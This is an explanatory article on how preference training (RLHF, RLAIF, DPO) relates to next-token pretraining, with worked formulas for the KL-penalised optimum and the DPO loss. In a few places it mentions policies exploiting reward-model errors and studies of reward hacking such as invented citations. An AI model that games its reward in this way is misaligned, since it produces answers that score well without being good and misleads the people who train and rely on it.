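# How preference-based post-training relates to next-token pretraining in language models

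## The two training stages and the question between them

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers train one in two broad stages. In pretraining, they train the network on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, solely to predict what comes next, which produces a *base model*. In post-training, they turn the base model into something people can use directly, such as a chat assistant.

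*Preference training* is the part of post-training that trains a model on judgements of which answers are better. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLAIF, an AI model makes the judgements instead of people. Three newer methods, DPO, IPO and KTO, use the judgements without a reinforcement-learning loop. All of these methods start from a model whose abilities came largely from predicting text, but they train it for a different objective. Researchers disagree about whether preference training leaves the model's original abilities unchanged, only directs how they are used, or changes them, partly because they interpret the question differently.

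### Predicting the next token

The pieces of text, called *tokens*, are short words, parts of longer words, and punctuation marks. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the example "So long and thanks for". A model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next token, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

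Training works on the same probabilities. At each position the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Averaged over T positions, this is the cross-entropy loss:

L = (1/T) Σₜ −log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ)

If the text continues with "all", the loss at that position is −ln 0.44 ≈ 0.82 nats (the unit for natural logarithms); if it continues with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08 ≈ 2.53 nats. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss. At every position the model receives the true preceding text, never its own earlier output.

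Lowering this loss moves the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the training text. Suppose a context continues with "all" 70% of the time and "the" 30% of the time. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61 nats. An overconfident model, at 0.9 and 0.1, has a loss of 0.76, and one that splits them evenly has 0.69. In general, if q is the true distribution of continuations and p is the model's, the average loss equals H(q) + KL(q‖p). The entropy H(q) depends only on the text. The KL divergence measures how far p is from q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals q. Most long contexts occur just once, so a model has to generalise from similar ones, which takes knowledge. For example, a network cannot reliably give high probability to the right ending of "The square root of 4 is" without having learned some arithmetic.

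### From base model to assistant

A base model's probabilities are thus estimates of how a document would continue, and the likely continuation is not always what a user wants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares two continuations of the fragment "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, gives "George W. Bush", names the governor of Florida, and then moves on to an executive order, an internet gambling deadline, a treaty on plant varieties and what kind of calendar year 2009 was. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training a Llama 3.1 base model, replies in two sentences that Bush was the president and that he served from January 2001 to January 2009. Both outputs contain the right name, but the post-trained model treats the fragment as a question and stops once it has answered.

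Models can fail more badly when given instructions. In a chapter on post-training, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) reproduce an example in which an early GPT model received "Translate to French: The small dog" and continued the text in English, describing the dog crossing the road. In *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios that GPT-3 was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage."

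The usual remedy is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) followed by preference training. In SFT, developers keep the next-token loss but train on prompts paired with good answers. The template for this sequence is InstructGPT, OpenAI's post-trained version of GPT-3, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers. Labellers then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team used these rankings to train a *reward model*, which scores answers. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts to train the SFT model to produce answers with high scores.

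Recent models often add reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, in which a program tests whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code works. According to Lambert, Tülu 3 went through SFT on about a million examples, preference training on about a million pairs of answers, and then a small run of this kind of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts. Pretraining now has several stages too. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) lists 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining, roughly 100 billion more on text rich in science and reasoning, and an extension to longer documents. These stages produce the checkpoint it calls the base model, which then goes through SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning and distillation from several teacher models.

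This order is conventional but has exceptions. The developers of Mellum 2 went straight from SFT to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in their data could be checked automatically, so they didn't need a reward model, which would have added noise. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, developers of reasoning and agent models often skip preference training. DeepSeek alternated between methods for R1, starting with a little SFT, then a long run of reinforcement learning, then more SFT on about 800,000 samples, and finally a round of reinforcement learning that combined checkable tasks with reward models.

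### Unlocking or changing

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, is a well-known early statement of the idea that post-training brings out what pretraining taught. One way to think of the training, OpenAI wrote, is that it "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to elicit through prompting alone. OpenAI reasoned that the procedure had little room to teach anything new because it used "less than 2% of the compute and data" of pretraining. The paper's figures support the claim about compute, with 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT and 60 for reinforcement learning, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3.

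Ouyang and colleagues also report more direct signs of what the base model could already do. When asked what a list does in a piece of code, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options and no answer, while InstructGPT gave an explanation that was not quite correct. But GPT-3 did answer the question in about half of its attempts. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but in only 71% when GPT-3 was given a well-chosen prompt with examples. Since a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, whatever performance it recovers was already within the base model's abilities.

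The argument from post-training's small compute budget is weaker than these observations. A small budget may limit how much new knowledge post-training can add, but suppressing or redirecting a behaviour could take little compute. The premise is also less true than it was, since developers now use a growing share of their compute for reinforcement learning.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues generalized the idea in *LIMA* (2023) as the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. They proposed that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, their word for the later training, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users." They inferred that a rather small set of examples should be enough for alignment, and supported this with a model they fine-tuned on 1,000 examples and no preference data.

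The word "subdistribution" has a fairly exact reading. A base model's distribution over continuations y of a prompt x is a mixture over formats f:

p(y | x) = Σ_f p(f | x) · p(y | x, f)

After "What is the capital of France?" a base model may well continue with more quiz questions, as Lambert notes. Suppose it answers directly 5% of the time, and 95% of those direct answers are "Paris". On a strict reading of the hypothesis, post-training raises the 5% to nearly 100% and leaves the 95% unchanged. The hypothesis would be false if post-training also substantially changed the probabilities within the direct-answer format, for instance by making correct answers more likely on questions where the base model's direct answers were mostly wrong.

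There is evidence that post-training does more than unlock existing capabilities. OpenAI's own announcement reported an "alignment tax," meaning that training only on customers' tasks could make the model worse at some academic ones. Ouyang and colleagues saw scores fall on tasks including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. There is also evidence that post-training can add capabilities. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites work in which SFT supplied capabilities that reinforcement learning struggled to discover by itself, because the model almost never earned a reward on the hardest problems.

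Lambert takes a position between the two. In the book, Lambert endorses the "elicitation" picture, in which post-training extracts a base model's potential, but rejects the word "superficial". Lambert argues that a few thousand examples can raise scores on chat benchmarks without improving harder skills, whereas reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems can get a base model to produce long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of tests. The earlier Interconnects essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* treated such gains as the strongest case for elicitation, on the grounds that the behaviours were already latent in the pretraining data. By November 2026, Lambert expected elicitation to be the right account only of lighter post-training.

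The same gains can be used to support both sides. The Allen Institute raised the average score of its small OLMoE model from 35 to 48 by redoing the post-training and leaving most of the pretraining alone. We can't tell from the score whether those thirteen points reflect hidden ability or new ability. It is no easier to tell what has happened when a behaviour becomes rarer. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that training may have removed the mechanism behind the behaviour, built a competing one, or only weakened the mechanism's effect on the output.

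### Three meanings of "intact"

The statement that post-training "leaves next-token prediction intact" can mean three different things: that the model still generates text from next-token probabilities, that training still minimises the next-token loss, or that the model still predicts ordinary text well.

Post-training does not change how a model generates text. The model still assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program still samples from those probabilities. Chat software turns the whole conversation into one sequence, with special markers to show who is speaking, and the model continues from the marker that opens the assistant's turn. This is true by construction for both RLHF and DPO. It would also be true of a model that training had ruined, so it is not evidence that the model's abilities survived post-training.

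Whether training still minimises the next-token loss depends on the stage. SFT does, though on a narrow kind of text and often with only the answer's tokens counted. Preference training in general does not: it learns from whole answers and from which of them is better, so no single correct next token enters into it. But developers can put the old loss back. The final InstructGPT models have an extra term in their reinforcement-learning objective,

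γ · E[log π(x)],

where x is text from the pretraining data, π(x) is the probability that the model in training gives to it, and γ sets the weight of the term. Maximising it is ordinary next-token training. Ouyang and colleagues added it to repair the falling benchmark scores, and it worked better than holding the model closer to its starting point, although some of the losses remained.

How well the post-trained model still predicts ordinary text has to be measured, by comparing its L with the base model's on text that neither has trained on. The choice of objective does not determine the result, since a model can stop training on a task and stay good at it. The result is also a poor guide to how useful the model is. Ouyang and colleagues found that the loss of their SFT models on held-out data stopped improving after one pass through the examples, but they trained for sixteen because reward-model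 scores and human ratings kept rising. Zhou and colleagues saw no correlation between perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) and the quality of answers, and chose among versions of their model by hand.

### Which stage caused the change

Most comparisons of a base model with its chat version cannot isolate the effect of preference training. Llama 3.1 405B Base went through SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks to become Tülu 3 405B, so the neat two-sentence answer about President Bush could come mostly from the SFT. The stages may also work differently. In controlled training runs, Wang and colleagues found that SFT substantially altered the internal representations tied to a behaviour, while training on a reward changed the behaviour but left those representations largely unchanged. Comparing models before and after the whole pipeline would mix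 the two effects.

The problem is worse with closed models. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of invented references, excludes them from its main tests because, without a base model for comparison, researchers can't separate the effect of post-training from the model's other peculiarities. It instead uses families whose developers publish a checkpoint after each stage, two from Tülu 3 and one from OLMo 2. *Coopshift* (2026), on cooperation between language models, assembles seven such families, each with a base, an SFT and a preference-trained checkpoint. Even then, researchers have to choose the base model carefully. The InternLM2 family has two candidates, one of which had additional pretraining that the SFT model never received. Comparing against that one would add a difference in pretraining to the difference being studied.

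Staged checkpoints reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the effect of each stage depends on the model it starts from. *Primitives and Paths* reports experiments in which reinforcement learning after SFT tended to concentrate the model's output on fewer answers, while reinforcement learning directly on the base model could improve its success both on a single attempt and over many attempts. It also cites work in which SFT checkpoints with higher accuracy sometimes became weaker models after identical reinforcement learning. The difference between an SFT checkpoint and its DPO successor is therefore the effect of DPO on that particular SFT model with that data, and it may differ in another model family.

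## What RLHF and RLAIF optimise

Once a reward model can score answers, developers train the language model to produce high-scoring ones, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. This optimisation problem has an exact solution. If training worked perfectly, RLHF would multiply the starting model's probability of each answer by a factor that depends only on the answer's score, then rescale the results to sum to one.

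### From comparisons to scores

A preference record consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. To learn from such records, developers need an assumption about how people choose. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden reward r, and the chance that a labeller prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

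P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is 1 higher than the other's wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is 2 higher wins 88%.

The reward model that estimates r is usually a language model with a different output layer. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues took a version of GPT-3 with six billion parameters, replaced the layer that produces token probabilities with one that produces a single number, and trained it to minimise

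−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Like the pretraining loss, the reward model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed outcome, which here is a labeller's choice between two whole answers. The loss is 0.31 nats if the reward model scores the preferred answer one point higher than the other, and 1.31 nats if it scores it one point lower.

The scores are rough. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and in cross-validation, reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training data about 70% of the time. The scores also have no fixed zero. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) points out that comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices. The constant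 cancels out of the solution below.

### Reward minus a penalty

Once developers have a reward model, they train the policy π, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over whole answers. The standard objective is

J(π) = E_x [ E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ]

The first term is the average reward of the model's own answers. The second measures how far the model's distribution has moved from that of the reference model π_ref, a frozen earlier version of the model. The coefficient β is the penalty, in units of reward, for each nat of departure.

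Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that reward alone is a poor objective because the average reward is highest when the model always gives the single top-scoring answer. A perfectly trained model would therefore collapse onto that answer, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Ouyang and colleagues had a more practical reason for using the KL penalty. A policy that stays near the SFT model is less likely to find answers that score well only because of the reward model's mistakes.

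During training, a program samples an answer, scores it and adjusts the weights. The gradient of the objective for one prompt is

∇J = E_{y∼π} [ (r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))) · ∇ log π(y|x) ]

The logarithm of an answer's probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. An update is therefore much like next-token training on text that the model has just written, except that each answer has a weight. Practical algorithms subtract a baseline from the weight, so answers that do better than expected become more probable and those that do worse become less probable. Ordinary next-token training has no negative weights and uses text that the model didn't write. PPO, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, also limits how far one round of updates can usefully move the probabilities.

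### The exact solution

For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) [ r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) ]

Since r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)) )

The lower part of the fraction is nearly a probability distribution over answers, but it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β), gives a proper distribution:

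π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the objective is

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence vanishes only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. (DPO begins from this same formula and solves it for the reward.)

Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers, with these rewards and reference probabilities:

| | Reward | Reference | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
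|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.00000001 |
| Answer B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.0001 |
| Answer C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.9999 |
| Average reward | | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 2.00 |
| KL from reference, in nats | | 0 | 0.30 | 1.06 | 2.30 |

With β at 1, the three weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, 0.3 × e ≈ 0.815 and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.739. Dividing each by their sum, about 2.154, gives probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. C has the highest reward but is still less likely than B, because B was three times as likely under the reference model. C overtakes B only when β falls below 1/ln 3, or about 0.91. A policy that always answered C would get the full reward of 2, but it would diverge from the reference by ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats. With β at 1, its net value would be −0.30, which is lower than the reference model's 0.50.

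If we added an answer D with a reward of 10 and a reference probability of zero, its weight would be zero times e^10, so its probability would stay at zero whatever the reward. A real language model never gives a sequence a probability of exactly zero, but it can give one a probability so low that training never samples it and so never rewards it. The dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds capabilities is partly about how much this restricts RLHF in practice.

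The formula also implies that an answer with some probability under the reference model always keeps some, though it can be too little for the answer ever to appear in practice. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) considers two answers to which the reference model gives equal probability, with rewards that differ by 0.1. At a β of 0.001, which the paper describes as commonly used, the higher-reward answer becomes e^100 (more than 10^43) times as probable as the other. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the guarantee of nonzero probability to argue that the KL penalty prevents collapse, which is true only in a formal sense.

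### Preference training as a Bayesian update

Korbak and colleagues interpret the solution as an application of Bayes' rule. The reference distribution is the prior, e^(r/β) is the likelihood of the evidence, and π* is the posterior. To make the likelihood a probability, they assume rewards of zero or less and treat e^r as the probability that an answer is acceptable. For example, if r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, the optimum is the original model's distribution over texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive.

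The three-answer example fits this if we subtract 2 from each reward, which doesn't change the optimum. The probabilities of being acceptable are then 0.14 for A, 0.37 for B and 1 for C, and Bayes' rule gives the same optimal probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Halving β squares each likelihood, which has the same effect as updating on the same evidence twice.

On this reading, it should in principle be possible to get the effect of perfect RLHF without training the model. With β at 1, a program could sample answers from the reference model and keep A 14% of the time, B 37% of the time and C always. The kept answers would follow π* exactly. The program would keep about 29% of all samples, or about 15% if β were 0.5. Korbak and colleagues count this kind of filtering as another way to approximate the same posterior.

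In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) built a more efficient version for agents whose weights they could not access. Their program runs several attempts at a task in parallel, uses a small trained model to estimate how promising each one is, and periodically drops weak attempts and duplicates strong ones. They tested it on online shopping, simulated science experiments and a crafting game. It beat prompting and, with enough computation per task, GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the model's weights. Selecting among an unchanged model's outputs can therefore rival training on some tasks, though the trained models may have learned more than how to select.

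Under the Bayesian reading, the RLHF optimum only reweights answers that the reference model could already give, which seems to favour the superficial alignment hypothesis. But the strict version of the hypothesis also requires the probabilities within each format to stay the same, and this happens at the optimum only if all answers in the same format have equal rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, for any β, two answers with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference model.

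In the earlier example, "Paris" makes up 95% of the base model's direct answers to the question about France's capital. If the reward depended only on directness, that share would not change. But labellers also care whether an answer is correct. If "Paris" scores just 0.3 more than the wrong direct answers and β is 0.1, its share rises to 99.7%. If labellers preferred a popular misconception, the misconception's share would rise in the same way. So even an ideal Bayesian update can change which facts a model states, depending on what the reward model scores highly.

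### How actual training departs from the ideal

The prior in this argument is typically the SFT model, which developers use as the reference, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, although Korbak and colleagues describe it as a pretrained model. The penalty then limits how far the model moves from the SFT model, however far SFT has already moved it from pretraining. Some pipelines do much more training before RLHF. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put RLHF last of eight stages, after SFT and six others that cover reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use, because they wanted to limit how long the model trained on a reward it could exploit.

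The reference model can also change between training rounds. The pipeline in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) starts with the SFT model as the reference and uses the latest fine-tuned checkpoint in later rounds. The penalty then limits how much the model changes in each round, but not the total change. If the rewards stayed the same and each round reached its optimum, two rounds with β = 1 would produce the same policy as one round with β = 0.5.

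Training also only approximates the optimum. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the network may be unable to represent the ideal posterior. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines this case for rewards that only mark an answer right or wrong. When β is small and the network cannot represent the target posterior, a slightly higher share of correct answers outweighs any amount of resemblance to the original model. The objective then favours policies that repeat a narrow set of correct answers, even though the target keeps the full variety.

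Korbak and colleagues also note that their account does not yet explain why average reward in Anthropic's RLHF experiments rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model (Bai et al., 2022). The formula does produce this relation in the simple case where rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is s, the optimum for a given β gains s²/β in reward at a divergence of s²/(2β²), so the gain is s times the square root of twice the divergence. But a model partway through training need not be the optimum for any β, so this is at best part of an explanation.

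The size of β matters more than either of these complications. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02. At that value, a one-point lead in reward, which the Bradley-Terry model equates with winning 73% of comparisons, multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by e^50. The probabilities of long answers can differ by similar factors, since half a nat per token over a hundred tokens also comes to e^50, but this is still a very strong update for evidence as weak as a 73% win rate.

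Recent reinforcement learning on checkable tasks uses similar or smaller coefficients. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) sets β at 0.001, and *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which retrains the 1B version of OLMo 2, sets it at 0.01. These numbers are hard to compare because doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, and the OLMo 2 study multiplies its checker's score by ten and normalises within groups of answers. With β at zero, the reference disappears from the objective, and any remaining resemblance to it comes from where training started, how long it ran and what text it used.

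### Two directions of KL divergence

Next-token training and RLHF can both be described as moving a model towards a target distribution, but they measure the distance in opposite directions. Next-token training minimises KL(q ‖ p), where q is the distribution of the training text and p is the model, so the samples come from the text. RLHF minimises KL(π ‖ π*), where π is the model and π* is the target, so the samples come from the model.

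Pretraining computes its loss on samples from the data, while RLHF computes it on samples from the model. The pretraining loss is high wherever the model gives little probability to text that people wrote, so the model has to cover all of that text, including the rare parts. The RLHF loss is high when the model produces answers that are unlikely under the target, but it rises little if the model never produces some of the good ones. Suppose a target splits its probability evenly between two good answers, and a model always gives the first. The divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, in the RLHF direction and infinite in the pretraining direction. This is why the pretraining direction, or forward KL, is called "mass-covering" and the RLHF direction, or reverse KL, is called "mode-seeking".

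GX-Chen and colleagues argue that people rely too heavily on these labels. Both divergences are zero at the same point, so a flexible enough model trained to the optimum would reach π* in either case. If its answers then lacked variety, the cause would be π* itself, which concentrates on high-reward answers when β is small. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related argument that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, while the KL penalty counteracts it. RLHF therefore favours high-reward regions both because π* gives them more probability and because a model that falls short of π* incurs little penalty for covering only some of them.

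Next-token training could therefore, in principle, also reach the RLHF optimum, given text sampled from π*. GX-Chen and colleagues observe that some methods approximate this by generating many answers, keeping the high-scoring ones and fine-tuning on them. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) uses the next-token loss to teach preferences during pretraining. Its models learned to imitate web text conditional on a score for how well the text matched human preferences, and this worked better than the other ways of adding feedback to pretraining that the thesis tried.

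The penalty term, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is also averaged over the trained model's own answers, which limits what it can protect. The opposite divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), equals the increase in next-token loss, summed over an answer, on text that the reference model would have written, so it better measures whether the trained model still predicts what it used to predict. In the three-answer example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the penalised divergence from 1.06 to 2.30 nats, close to its ceiling of ln 10. The opposite divergence rises from 1.11 to 12.70 nats, because answer A, once the most likely, has become almost impossible. *ARMOR* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in real reinforcement-learning runs. Raising β sharply reduced the penalised divergence, but the opposite divergence fell much more slowly and stayed disproportionately large.

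Reinforcement learning can erase less of a model's earlier abilities than SFT does, although the points above might suggest the opposite. Lambert, who raises the same expectation, explains that SFT on outside text makes answers the model considered unlikely more probable. Other answers must then become less probable, possibly at the expense of old skills. Reinforcement learning can shift probability among answers that the model already gives and leave the rest alone. The experiments in *Retaining by Doing* (2025) support this explanation. Across several tasks and model families, reinforcement learning caused substantially less forgetting than SFT while achieving strong performance on the new task. This was mainly because the model trained on its own samples, and the KL penalty mattered less. The result weakens the claim by Korbak and colleagues that KL regularisation accounts for RLHF's success,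 at least where success means keeping old abilities.

### Adding the next-token loss back

The standard objective covers only answers to the training prompts. It contains no term for how well the model predicts a news article or a page of code, so predictions there can drift as training changes the shared weights. The pretraining term in InstructGPT's final objective fills this gap. Ouyang and colleagues call the full objective PPO-ptx:

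E_{x, y∼π} [ r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)) ] + γ · E_{x∼pretraining} [ log π(x) ]

The InstructGPT paper set γ, the weight on the pretraining term, at 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every answer sampled in reinforcement learning. The preceding SFT stage also included 10% pretraining data. Maximising the pretraining term is equivalent to minimising the forward KL divergence from the pretraining text to the model, so PPO-ptx uses forward KL on pretraining text and reverse KL on sampled answers.

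In principle, the preference and pretraining parts of the objective need not conflict. A network with unlimited capacity could give the RLHF optimum after a customer's prompt and still predict web text perfectly, as long as it could tell customer prompts from web text. The InstructGPT results are consistent with this, since the extra pretraining term repaired much of the damage to benchmark scores but made little difference to how much labellers liked the answers. Much of the damage therefore seems to be a side effect of changing shared weights rather than something the preferences required.

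Recipes published in 2025 and 2026 differ in whether and how they combine next-token training with reinforcement learning. The OLMo 2 retraining in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* uses the next-token loss in late pretraining and SFT, but its reinforcement-learning stages use only a policy-gradient objective and a KL penalty. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* keeps a next-token "PTX" term but computes it on SFT examples, because the original pretraining data is unavailable. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) combines reinforcement learning with next-token training on worked solutions, and weights the two losses for each question according to how often the model's attempts succeed.

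The effect of a next-token term depends on the data it uses. On pretraining text, it directly rewards the model for predicting ordinary documents. On SFT examples or worked solutions, it keeps the probability of good answers high, and any benefit for predicting web text is indirect. A next-token term therefore does not necessarily preserve what the model learned in pretraining.

### When an AI model does the judging

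In RLAIF, an AI model labels the answers instead of a person, but the objective keeps the same form. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists AI feedback alongside human comparisons as a format for preference data, and describes it as easier to scale but liable to inherit the judge's biases. In the usual pipeline, the judge's choices train a reward model just as a person's would, and the formula for the optimum stays the same.

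An early example is *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave a model two answers and a written principle, and asked which answer fitted the principle better. They used these labels for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness. The judge's label came from its next-token probabilities for the two options, so it could express a degree of confidence. If the judge gives the first answer a probability p of being better, the reward-model loss becomes

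−p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)

where Δ is the first answer's reward minus the second's. The loss is lowest when Δ equals log(p / (1 − p)). A judge that is 80% confident thus asks for a gap of 1.39 points. In this way, one model's next-token predictions become the target for another model's preference training.

*RLAIF* (Lee et al., Google, 2023) also describes a variant with no separate reward model. During reinforcement learning, the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the judge's probability for each and then rescaled. This avoids the problem that a fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers drift from its training data. The variant also drops the Bradley-Terry step, so a one-point difference in reward no longer corresponds to a 73% preference, and a β chosen for one kind of reward may be far too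 weak or too strong for the other.

The exponential in the optimum magnifies small biases, whether the judge is a human or an AI model. If a judge adds an unwarranted 0.1 to the reward for answers that sound confident, then with β at 0.02 the optimum multiplies the odds of those answers by e^5, or about 150.

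## What DPO, IPO and KTO optimise

RLHF needs a separate reward model, and the language model has to write new answers throughout training. DPO, IPO and KTO need neither. Each turns the judgements into a loss that gradient descent lowers by updating the language model directly, usually on a fixed set of answers. The losses use the same log-probabilities as next-token training, but subtract the reference model's log-probabilities from them. DPO and IPO depend only on the gap between the resulting values for the preferred and rejected answers, and training with them often makes both answers less likely.

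### From the RLHF optimum to the DPO loss

DPO (direct preference optimization) starts from the exact RLHF solution, in which the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and divides by Z. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved this formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

In the three-answer example with β at 1, the optimum raises the probability of answer C from 0.1 to 0.343, a log-ratio of 1.23. It lowers the probability of answer A from 0.6 to 0.279, a log-ratio of −0.77. Log Z is 0.77, and adding it to each log-ratio gives back the original rewards of 2 for C and 0 for A.

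For a language model, Z is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z cancels in that difference. What remains is β times the margin

h = log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))

which measures how far training has raised the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Putting βh in place of the reward difference in the reward model's loss gives

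L_DPO = −log σ(βh)

Minimising this loss fits a reward model whose score for an answer is β log(π/π_ref). The model is already the optimal policy for those scores, so no second stage is needed. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to six billion parameters, and it did at least as well as RLHF with PPO.

RLHF and DPO share an optimum under the Bradley-Terry assumption, but the DPO loss can have many other minimisers. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that, for each prompt, the loss constrains only the ratios between the probabilities of answers that appear in the data. Suppose labellers compare only A and C, and prefer C 88% of the time, as the rewards imply. The loss is then lowest whenever the policy makes C 1.23 times as likely as A. The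 RLHF optimum meets this condition and gives B a probability of 0.38. A policy with A at 0.045, C at 0.055 and B at 0.90 also meets it, but scores only 0.17 on the RLHF objective, compared with 0.77 for the optimum and 0.50 for the reference model before DPO training.

### A signed next-token update

A gradient-descent step on one pair moves the weights in the direction

β · σ(−βh) · [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)]

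The bracket raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−βh) is the probability of the wrong ordering under the model's implicit rewards. It is 0.5 at the start, when the model equals the reference and h is zero. It would be 0.88 if βh were −2 and falls to 0.12 once βh reaches 2, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin contribute little. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this factor could cause the model to degenerate.

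An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the bracket is the update SFT would make on the preferred answer minus the update it would make on the rejected one. All the tokens in a pair share one weight, whether or not they affected the labeller's choice. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2025) quotes a pair from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, in which "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" was preferred to "Dan got coke out of the cooler". The updates for the shared first word cancel because it has the same context in both answers. Every later token in the rejected sentence gets a negative update, even though the sentence gives the same information as the preferred one.

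While pretraining fits the distribution of the text, DPO fits the odds that people choose one answer over another. The DPO loss depends on the model's probabilities only through h, so dividing the probability of both answers by a hundred doesn't change the loss.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, identify a case in which the two targets coincide. Suppose that the preferred answers come from a distribution π_w and the rejected answers, independently, from a distribution π_l. The DPO optimum is then proportional to

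π_ref(y|x) · (π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x))^(1/β)

If the reference model writes the rejected answers and β is 1, then π_ref and π_l cancel, leaving π_w, which is also the target of SFT on the preferred answers. With β at 0.1, the ratio π_w/π_l is raised to the tenth power, so DPO does much more than imitate the preferred answers. An answer three times as common among the preferred answers as among the rejected ones has its weight multiplied by about 59,000. Treating the preferred and rejected answers as independent is a simplification, since in most datasets a labeller compares two answers to the same prompt and each answer's label depends on the other answer.

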